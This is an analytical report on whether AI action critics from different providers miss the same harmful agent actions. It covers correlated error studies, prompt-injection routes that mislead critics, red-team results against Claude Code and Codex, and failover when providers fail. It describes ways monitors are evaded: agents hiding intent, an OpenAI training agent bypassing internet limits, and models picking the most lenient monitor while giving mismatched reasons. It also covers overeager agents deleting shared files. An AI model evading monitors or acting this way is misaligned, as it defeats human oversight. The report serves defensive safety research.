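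Kim and colleagues' 60% measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong, so it can't be used as *r* in the formula above. A critic that can only approve or block can be wrong about a harmful action only by approving it, so two critics that are both wrong always agree. For critics, the relevant measure is how often both miss the same harmful action. The study's chance baseline is also too low, because it treats all wrong options as equally attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong option is.

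Kim and colleagues also tested using one model, the judge, to mark another model's answers against its own. The judge marks a wrong answer as right if it gave the same one. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, in some cases especially those from its own company. It also underrated models stronger than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. If critics of actions work in the same way, a weak critic from another company would share some of a strong agent's mistakes and block some good actions that it doesn't understand.

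### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about whether their mistakes overlap. The measure is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

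CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the agreement observed. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for the same option and add up the products. They then average over all the questions:

*c*_obs = average of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*) over the options *o*.

The other quantity, *c*_exp, is the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. If *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and a question has *n* options,

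*c*_exp = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1).

CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as their accuracy implies, positive when they agree more, and negative when they agree less. For example, two critics that each judge 90% of harmful actions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When two critics have the same miss rate and give only yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA over harmful actions equals *r*.

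Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

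A judge can favour an answer containing a mistake it would also make, even when the answer's author isn't named. Hiding the agent's identity from its critic would therefore not remove this bias. Khullar and colleagues tested a different effect when they named a patch's author and found that ratings barely changed. Goel and colleagues point out that they have shown only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

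They also grouped 130 models by accuracy and measured how similar each one was to models from other developers in the same group. More capable models were more similar to each other. If that trend has continued, the strongest critics available today share more blind spots with one another than weaker critics do.

Both studies tested models that are now outdated, mostly on multiple-choice questions with a known answer. Kim and colleagues also included 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, which require more judgement. Models' errors were correlated there too, and coming from the same company had only a small effect, which was not statistically significant. But rating a job applicant is still very different from deciding whether a user authorised a deletion.

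### Panels of newer models

Research from 2026 finds similar patterns in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a standard formula. For *k* judges with average correlation *r̄*,

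*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r̄*).

For nine judges this gives about 2.2. Adding more judges at the same correlation cannot raise the number above 1/*r̄*, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

Changing provider made little difference. The two pairs of models from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. The panel included GPT-4o and other older models, so even this study only partly covers current systems.

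*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different judges with publicly available weights, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained in the same way from different random starting points. In the example with 1,000 harmful actions, both judges would miss about 32 actions at the lower correlation and about 44 at the higher. Using a different model therefore helps, but these judges were choosing the better of two responses, not checking actions, and the comparison was with nearly identical models, not with different models from the same company.

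Errors are much more strongly correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites earlier work that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, these correlations depend on the questions, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction.

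Different models sometimes invent the same plausible names for packages, the bundles of ready-made code that coding agents often install from public registries. An attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with hostile code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) checked almost 200,000 outputs from five leading models against the registries and found 104 names that all five had invented. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

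A critic from another company might well accept one of those 104 names, because its own model tends to invent the same one. Ordinary software can look the name up in the registry and find that it isn't registered. This check fails once an attacker has registered the name, so a stricter rule would allow only packages that the project already uses.

### Dangerous commands judged by several companies' models

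The most relevant evidence comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which had critics from different companies judge the same 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. It compared three Claude models (a Haiku, a Sonnet and an Opus), GPT-5.5, and a set of 174 fixed rules that search a command for suspicious patterns.

Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of them would have gotten past both models. Instead, 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation (*r*) of about 0.43 between their errors.

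The critics could also refer an action to a person. In the next table, a referral counts as a miss because the critic has not stopped the action. The expected numbers are calculated from each critic's own miss rate.

| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 8 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 | 6 | 27 |
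| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 8 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and GPT-5.5 | 8 | 10 |

Replacing Haiku with GPT-5.5 as the partner for Opus reduced the number of actions both critics missed from 35 to 27, but GPT-5.5 also missed fewer actions on its own than Haiku did (55 against 76). Both pairs had more than four times as many joint misses as chance would produce. The improvement seems to come mostly from using a better critic, as it also seemed to in Song's reviews.

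The published counts imply correlations of 0.45 to 0.60 between pairs of Claude models and 0.33 to 0.41 between a Claude model and GPT-5.5. The lower correlations with GPT-5.5 may not show an advantage of using a second provider, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection, in batches of 90, with no record of the exact model version or instructions. Yang therefore added a DeepSeek model under better-documented conditions, on 431 of the dangerous actions. Its correlations were 0.40 to 0.44 with the three Claude models and 0.50 with GPT-5.5.

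Yang concludes that the well-documented pairs show no advantage from combining models from different companies, though the figures are consistent with a small one. If *r* were 0.5 within a company and 0.4 between companies, two critics that each miss 10% of harmful actions would both miss 55 of 1,000 if they came from the same company and 46 if they came from different ones. Nine fewer misses would be some improvement, but a customer could probably gain as much by choosing a slightly better critic from the same company.

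The results depend heavily on how Yang counts referrals. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, far more than any other critic. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions instead of 9.8%, and it shared six misses with Opus. The second provider then looks much better, but only if the person who receives the referral stops the action. Yang had no data on what that person would do, and the studies of human approvers give little reason for confidence that they would stop it.

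By contrast, the fixed rules' misses had almost no correlation with the models' misses, and the rules and Opus together missed only seven dangerous actions. Yang also measured what a further check would add to each possible group of three models. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 actions that all three models had failed to stop, while a fourth model caught 22. Rules that match text and models that interpret it seem to fail on different commands, at least in this collection.

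The project team had added new rules after seeing earlier failures on the largest set of cases, which gave the rules an advantage. On a separate set about cloud systems, which the rules weren't written for, they missed 53% of dangerous actions. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and the models all missed most cases, and the rules' errors were noticeably correlated with the models'. A check's own error rate is also a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. An extra set of cloud rules reduced the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but added nothing to a group of three models, which had already caught every additional dangerous action the new rules stopped.

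A medical experiment had a similar result. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in 416 logs of agents working with patients' files. Model judges combined with a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record caught 97% of the errors. The checker's access to the record may have mattered as much as its fixed rules, since the models also did much better once they could see the record system's actual responses.

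Yang's critics saw only the text of each action, without the user's request. The experiment therefore covers commands that are dangerous in themselves, such as one that leaks a password, and cannot measure whether critics make the same mistakes about what a user authorised. People or models also wrote the actions as test cases, so they were not mistakes made by a particular company's agent. A Claude agent's overeager actions might be harder for a Claude critic to catch than for another provider's critic, but the experiment did not test this.

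### Why models fail together

One likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same public web text, so a false belief or a habit that is common there can end up in all of them. They also use existing models to label or write training material for new ones, which can pass a mistake from one company's model to another's. The companies' model designs and training methods are similar too.

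Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes. Goel and colleagues found that the rise in similarity was more pronounced in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this later stage of training plays some part. A different internal design did not seem to be enough to make models diverse.

Critics can also fail together because some cases are simply harder than others. Yang cites a proof of this from 1985 by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who studied programs written by separate teams. Let *θ* be the probability that a critic misses a particular action, and suppose two critics have the same *θ* for each action but otherwise err independently. Over all harmful actions, the share that both miss is

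(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmful actions are hard to catch, and each of two critics misses 64% of those and 4% of the rest. Each critic then misses 100 actions, or 10%. Both miss about 41 of the hard ones and one or two of the others, for a total of about 42, rather than the 10 expected if their misses were independent. This can happen even if the critics share no training.

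If difficulty is the main cause of shared mistakes, a new provider won't help much, because its model will find the same actions hard. But difficulty is hard to measure. Yang estimated that it explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other checks' failures define a hard case. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed and found that it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions. The two results are compatible if some cases are hard for models in general but not for people. A person would then be a useful second check on those cases, if they paid attention.

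### Programs written separately

Long before language models existed, engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote settles any differences. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to the same specification, without communicating. The program had to use a set of radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

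According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the programmers interpreted ambiguous parts of the specification in the same way, chose similar designs and reasoned along similar lines. They had never discussed the task, so these similarities did not require a shared employer or copied code.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents from several companies. Forty-eight of the agents' programs, written in three programming languages, passed a preliminary test. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many pairs of programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

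Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry error. The specification asks whether three points can fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs, written by agents from different companies, took the shortcut of calculating the circle that passes through all three points. That circle can be enormous when the points lie almost in a line, even though a much smaller one would cover them.

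Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because at least two of their members had made the same mistake.

OpenAI's Codex was the one exception. None of its programs that passed the preliminary test failed on any of the million cases. A customer who had used Codex to check another company's agent could have caught the geometry mistake. This supports using a second provider, but the customer would have had to know in advance which one to choose, and Codex might do worse on another task.

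The user's request serves as the critic's specification. If the request is vague, such as "clean up old branches", every critic gets the same vague wording. A second company's model might interpret it more cautiously, but it has no extra information about what the user meant. Asking the user would provide that information, and a standing rule about the shared server might too.

Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 1,090 code implementations that rested on wrong assumptions, alongside correct ones by the same writers. None of the models was good at telling the two apart. The four Claude models and three Chinese models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

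In that experiment, the companies' models differed mainly in how readily they objected. If a customer with a lenient agent added a strict critic from another provider, the critic would catch many more mistakes, and the customer might attribute this to its different training. But a critic from the agent's own provider, instructed to object more often, might have caught as many mistakes and raised as many false alarms. Any comparison of providers has to measure false alarms as well as missed mistakes to tell these explanations apart.

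### Records that would settle the question

Determining whether two critics miss the same harmful actions requires paired records, which list each action and whether each critic missed it. Average miss rates don't contain this information. Anthropic has already published counts from paired records for its testers and auto mode, and the same four counts for two critics would be enough to calculate *r* directly.

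The test suggested earlier, in which critics from two companies judge the same actions by both companies' agents, could produce these records. It would need at least two critics from each company, all with similar miss rates, so that researchers could compare pairs from the same company with pairs from different companies. Every critic would need the same instructions and the same information, including the user's request. The researchers would have to record referrals separately from blocks, because referrals made a difference in Yang's results.

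The test would probably need several thousand harmful actions to reliably detect an advantage as small as the one Yang's figures allow. Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions would be far too few. If two critics each missed 17% of them, both would miss about five at *r* = 0.5 and about four at *r* = 0.4, and chance could easily produce a gap of one. Even with 1,000 harmful actions and a 10% miss rate, both critics would be expected to miss 55 and 46 actions at those correlations, a difference little larger than the normal random variation in either count.

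Companies that run agents at scale are the most likely to have that many actions, but the actions may contain customers' code and passwords. The data Yang published with the study include every critic's verdict on each numbered case but leave out the text of the commands. A company could publish verdicts on real actions in the same way, and outsiders could calculate the correlations without seeing any customer's data.

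## Whether a critic can be misled about the action it judges

Yang's critics judged each command without any surrounding text, so misleading context did not cause their misses. A critic in a working product also reads other text, some of which can lead it to the wrong verdict. This affects the choice of provider, because a second critic adds little protection if the same text misleads both.

### Three routes to a wrong verdict

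Suppose an agent asks to delete files on a shared server after reading a document with a planted note claiming that the files are obsolete. If the critic's input includes that document, the note can mislead the critic as well as the agent.

The agent's own justifications can also mislead a critic, without any attacker. An agent that has mistaken shared files for its own will describe them as its own, and a critic that believes the description repeats the mistake. *OSReward* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that judge whether an agent operating a computer has finished its task. These judges relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success. Accepting unfinished work made up two-thirds of their errors and was the most common error of every judge, whichever company had developed it. Judging finished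 work is a different task from deciding whether to allow an action, but the result suggests that changing providers would not by itself stop a critic from believing the agent.

The user may also have said something that sounds like permission, such as "tidy up when you're done". The instruction is genuine, but it doesn't mention the server. A critic that treats it as consent approves a deletion the user never considered.

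### What Anthropic withholds

Anthropic protects the critic from hostile content and the agent's justifications mainly by withholding both. Anthropic says the software removes even the descriptions that the agent attaches to its commands, so the critic sees only the user's messages and the executable part of each tool call.

A separate check, called a probe, scans web pages, files and command output before they reach the agent, and adds a warning if something looks like an injection. The probe doesn't approve or block actions. To do harm, an injection has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and produce an action that looks acceptable to a critic that never read the injected text.

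The critic did worse on the 52 real overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter transcript is easier to read and lets the agent's framing influence the decision less. But it doesn't say how much worse the critic did, and with only 52 cases, one extra miss raises the miss rate by almost two percentage points. It also reports only the combined effect of adding both kinds of text, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the agent's prose, the tool results or the extra length. The *OSReward* findings make the prose a plausible cause.

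OpenAI's critic, by contrast, reads the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning. It still caught 99.3% of the most serious synthetic injections, so a critic can evidently be useful even if it reads untrusted text. However, Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether those injections targeted the critic or only the agent. A critic that ignores instructions meant for another model might still follow instructions meant for itself.

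Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a trade-off in how much text to give a critic. The critic needs enough detail to understand an action, but extra text raises the cost, slows the verdict, increases the risk of prompt injection and can make the critic less accurate.

Even Anthropic's critic takes some input from the project's files. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent also reads, so a user can write a rule such as "never force push" once to guide both models. But the critic ignores any settings in the project folder that define the critic's own rules, because a downloaded project could otherwise give itself exceptions.

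### The cost in lost provenance

Withholding tool results also removes the record of where information, such as a job's number, came from. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for protection against injection.

The gap can lead to mistakes in either direction. For example, the critic assumes that a code repository is private unless it has evidence that the repository is public. The agent can run a command to find out, but when Claude Code itself sends the request to the critic, the critic sees the command but not its output. If the repository is public, the critic is then more likely to let confidential material through. The user can say in a message whether the repository is public, and Claude Code now looks up the destination of code uploads itself.

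Anthropic prefers to block a deletion when the critic lacks information about it. Programs often store a folder's location under a short name, called a variable, and use that name to delete the folder. If the critic's transcript doesn't show the variable's value, the critic can't know what the command would delete, so Anthropic has it block forced deletions of whole folders. The critic lifts the block if the user names the exact location or the agent repeats the command with the location written out.

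For a harmless deletion, this usually adds one retry. But the critic can't tell from the location alone what is in the folder. In the earlier case of the 48,218 deleted files, it would not have known that links in the test folder led to the developer's live work. Finding that out would have required looking inside the folder, and unless trusted software does that, the critic has to rely on the agent.

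Other default rules protect the information the critic does receive. The critic trusts only the servers configured for the project when the session began, so the agent can't make a new destination trusted by adding it later. It also blocks writes to Claude Code's saved session transcripts.

### Consent that does not cover the action

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the critic misread what the user had consented to. Withholding text from it can't prevent this, because the critic has to read the user's messages to know what the user wants.

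Misreading consent is so harmful partly because of the order in which the critic applies its rules. Hard denials come first, and nothing can override them. The critic then applies the ordinary block rules, then the exceptions, and finally the user's explicit intent, which can override an ordinary block. When the critic mistakes a vague remark for explicit intent, it cancels a correct block. Anthropic could remove the override, but the critic would then refuse actions that users had clearly requested.

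The choice of test cases probably matters too. An overeager agent tries to do something related to the user's request, so the conversation nearly always contains words that resemble permission. Mistakes about consent would probably explain fewer misses in a set of outright attacks, where the action has little to do with the request.

Anthropic's guide now says that asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, while asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The critic's March instructions made much the same distinction, but the critic still missed 17% of the overeager actions, so a clear rule doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it correctly.

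Codex has a more precise way to record consent. When a user approves a denied action for its one retry, OpenAI's software adds a marker to the critic's input that covers only that exact action, not similar ones later. With this marker, the critic doesn't have to infer what a casual remark was meant to cover. But the marker helps only after the critic has blocked an action. If the critic approves a harmful action because it misinterpreted the user, the user doesn't get to decide whether the action should go ahead.

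A developer could ask for the same precision before every risky action, but that would bring back the approval prompts that critics replaced. Apollo Research describes this problem as unresolved, especially for tasks that run for hours or days. The user may have agreed to the overall task without foreseeing a particular command.

### Two outside tests

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. The test used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run 10 times per model. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud. OpenAI's model was GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these results:

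| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models, no added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

The zero for auto mode is very weak evidence about the critic, because the agents resisted almost every attack without help and the critic had almost nothing to stop. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

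The critic may have made more of a difference in the Codex results. Successful attacks fell from 137 of 720 in Full Access mode to 42 with Auto-review, a drop of about 69%. But Full Access also removes the sandbox, so some of the improvement may have come from the sandbox.

The comparison between the products has other limits. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying models, and notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared, which could change them.

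Zero successes in 720 attempts still leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. If the attempts were all independent, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent cases, and the limit would be about 4%.

Willison responded to the results by asking for more independent confirmation. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he relayed a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger to have found an attack on auto mode that works about 80% of the time. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded, while Rehberger looked for a weakness in one product.

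Apollo Research's pilot, in which the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, is more informative about the critic itself. Apollo inserted the attacks into recorded sessions, so the critic had to judge harmful actions whether or not a real agent would have proposed them. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Neither company says who paid for the pilot. Apollo sells monitoring software and invites other developers to commission similar tests, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of work.

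Neither test paired an agent from one provider with a critic from another, so neither can show whether such a critic would be harder to mislead.

### An agent that hides its intent

OpenAI's own researchers misled its critic. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses, found cases where the critic approved commands it should have sent back. They don't report how often this happened. They were working on fixes but don't expect a critic of this type to provide firm guarantees.

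They also say that the critic does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could disguise its requests, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the critic doesn't check its actions. A critic from another provider would solve neither problem. It would read the same harmless-looking request, and it wouldn't see the work inside the sandbox unless the developer also changed when the critic runs.

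Trębacz and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards, including a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic also regards the critic and the monitor as complementary. A critic that never reads the reasoning can still block a harmful action that breaks a rule, even if the model conceals its motives. A monitor might catch a plan whose individual steps all look innocent, if the model writes the plan down in its reasoning.

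### Leniency between related models

A critic could also judge an agent's actions too leniently because the two models are related. If so, a critic from another provider might be stricter, even without any attempt to mislead the critic. This differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model rates an action more leniently because the action appears as its own earlier turn.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared the support an answer received from a judge in its own model family with the support it received from judges in other families. Every family tested gave its own answers extra support. One possible reason is that answers from the same family are more familiar to the judge. Their average log-probability per token was 0.69 higher, so the judges rated each token about twice as likely on average.

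*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank eight unlabelled answers to medical questions. Judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did (95% interval 1.23 to 1.31). One of those two answers was always the judge's own, so the result doesn't show whether judges favoured their family's answers or only their own.

A third study, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), had mixed results. It used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Gemini scored GPT-5.4's descriptions 0.58 for quality, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.48. On a second measure, each judge scored its own family slightly higher than the other judge did. The study found no consistent family advantage, but with only two judges it could easily have missed one.

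All three studies concern written answers. A shell command is short and leaves little room for a recognisable style, so a preference for familiar writing may be weaker there. Khullar and colleagues note that a model may also favour certain answers because they are better, which would be harmless, or because its developer trained it to value different things. The second cause carries some risk for a critic, since an agent and a critic with the same values may both accept an action that the customer would have refused.

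### Whether a second provider makes deception harder

The main argument for a second provider is that text tuned to mislead one model may fail on another. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) offers some support. It tested models acting as judges by adding misleading cues to their prompts, including appeals to authority and to majority opinion. Accuracy on factual questions ranged from 50.5% to 97.0%, depending on the model and the cue, and every model fell below 91% on at least one cue.

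Having a model from the same family check the verdict recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A model from another family could do better, but the best choice depended on the kind of misleading text. A customer choosing a second critic would have to guess which kind that critic will face. The study used older models such as GPT-4o and tested them on questions and preferences, not on an agent's actions.

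Trajectory Labs' results are less encouraging. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Claude model, yet they succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode and almost never against the newer Claude models. Text tuned to one provider's model can therefore work on another's. However, these figures are for agents rather than critics. Running the 42 attacks that got past Auto-review through a Claude critic would have shown directly whether a second provider could help.

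A second critic may receive the same misleading record as the first. Both critics will read any false statement by the agent that the software passes on, and neither will know about the links in a folder if the software leaves them out.

Giving the critics different information might therefore help more than getting them from different companies. One critic could read only the user's messages and the commands, as Anthropic's does, while the other also reads the tool results, as OpenAI's does. Planted text in a web page would reach only the second critic, but that critic could also check where the agent found a job number. One provider could run both critics, and a customer with two providers could still give both critics the same input.

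The second critic also has to be able to block an action the first has approved. If either critic can approve an action alone, misleading the weaker one is enough to get a harmful action through. Two critics that each miss 10% of harmful actions, with independent errors, would let 19% through under that rule, almost twice as many as one critic alone.

The risk is greater if the agent can choose which critic reviews its actions. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models could switch on monitoring of their own behaviour and choose the monitor. Most consistently chose the most lenient one, although the reasons they gave, such as avoiding the delay of human review, did not match that pattern. A developer who adds a second critic should let the software decide which actions each critic reviews, and should not let an agent resubmit a refused action to the other critic.

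## What happens when a provider fails, changes or withdraws a model

A critic's error rate applies only to the tested model, and only while that model is running. Providers have outages, update models without announcing it, change the rules on what a model may do, and sometimes withdraw a model or cut off a customer. Outages and lost access are easy to notice because the critic's verdicts stop arriving. After an unannounced update or a rule change, the critic keeps answering but may no longer judge actions as it did in testing.

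A critic from another provider protects against some of these events but increases exposure to others. The effect depends largely on whether that critic must approve every action or only takes over when the usual critic is unavailable.

### When the critic does not answer

If an agent tries to delete old branches from a shared server while the critic's model is down, Claude Code fails closed and holds the command, whereas a system that failed open would run it.

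It's less clear what Codex does when its reviewer fails. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The documentation doesn't state outright that the action stays blocked after a timeout, or explain what happens if the reviewer returns an error. But only actions that need approval go to the reviewer, so one that gets no verdict should not run.

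Timeouts may also weaken Codex's cap on consecutive denials, because any result other than a denial resets the count. If a timeout counts as such a result, an agent whose critic often times out gets more attempts before it reaches the cap. The cap on denials among the last fifty reviews would still apply.

Failing open adds little harm when outages are short and random. In the earlier invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. If the critic is down 0.5% of the time, about 50 actions go unreviewed, and on average 0.1 of those is harmful. By comparison, the critic mistakenly approves about two harmful actions while it is working. Failing closed would hold up the same 50 actions, which is about as many harmless actions as the critic blocks by mistake.

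That calculation does not hold if someone is trying to get past the critic. An attacker who can overload the critic, or plant text that makes it time out, can choose when actions run unchecked. The calculation also does not hold for long interruptions. If the agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and the critic is unavailable for 19 days, a system that fails open runs about 380 harmful actions, compared with about 38 if the critic had been working.

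A safeguard can also fail open by accident. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

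Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found another weakness in OpenAI's internal system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An action that never reaches the critic produces neither a denial nor a timeout, so software that watches only for those will miss it. It is safer to run a risky action only if its approval has been recorded.

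### The availability of two critics

If two critics are each available for a share *a* of the time and their outages are independent, both are available at once for *a*² of the time, and at least one for 1 − (1 − *a*)². The table uses *a* = 99.5%.

| Arrangement | Available | Unavailable per year |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two critics, both must approve | 99.0% | 87 hours |
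| Two critics, one stands by for the other | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |

When both critics must approve an action, an outage at either one can stop the work, so the second critic adds a point of failure. Keeping the second critic as a standby removes a point of failure, since it can take over when the usual critic fails. But a standby doesn't catch harmful actions that the usual critic approves, because it isn't called while that critic is working. A customer can't get the full benefit of both arrangements from the same two critics. One compromise is to require both approvals when both critics are available and accept one during an outage, perhaps only for actions that are easy to undo.

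These figures cover only the critics, but the agent has to be running too. Suppose a provider's outages always take down all its models at once. If that provider supplies both the agent and the critic, the system is available 99.5% of the time. Moving the critic to a second provider reduces this to 99.0%. Keeping the original critic and adding a standby from the second provider leaves it at 99.5%, because whenever the original critic is down, so is the agent. To keep working through such an outage, the customer also needs a standby agent.

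A standby critic is more useful when one model fails but the provider's other models keep working. This can happen with Claude Code because Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model. In that case, though, the standby could be another Claude model.

### Faults that reach both providers

Two providers' outages are not fully independent if requests to both pass through the same service. If that service is available for a share *c* of the time, a critic with a standby is available for

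*c* × [1 − (1 − *a*)²].

If the router is available 99.9% of the time, overall availability is also about 99.9%. Downtime rises from 13 minutes a year to about nine hours, nearly all of it caused by the router.

On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude at the same time. Cloudflare traced the fault to an oversized configuration file, and most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Someone with an agent from one of those companies and a critic from the other could have lost both if their requests went through Cloudflare. A connection that avoided Cloudflare might have kept working.

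A shared cloud or account can cause the same problem. A customer may buy two companies' models through one cloud, in one region and with one login. If the cloud fails or suspends the account, both models stop. A shared spending limit can also stop both, since an agent stuck in a loop could use up the budget its critic needs.

A standby critic from another provider therefore needs its own route, login and budget. The customer should also test it by cutting off the usual critic, because a shared dependency is easy to miss on a diagram.

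### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and planned to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds later.

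A critic running on Fable 5 would have stopped without warning and stayed down for 19 days, or longer for a customer who used the model through one of those clouds. If the agent also ran on Fable 5, all work would have stopped. If the agent ran on another model, a system that failed closed would have held every action that needed review, and a system that failed open would have run all of them without review.

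None of the accounts of the suspension mentions a disabled critic. Claude Code's critic ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March, and AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026), a page that tracked the suspension, listed that model as still available. If the critic still ran on Sonnet 4.6 in June, the suspension would have stopped only the agents on Fable 5. The page also listed Fable 5 as suspended on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Switching to a different router could not restore access, because the developer had withdrawn the model itself.

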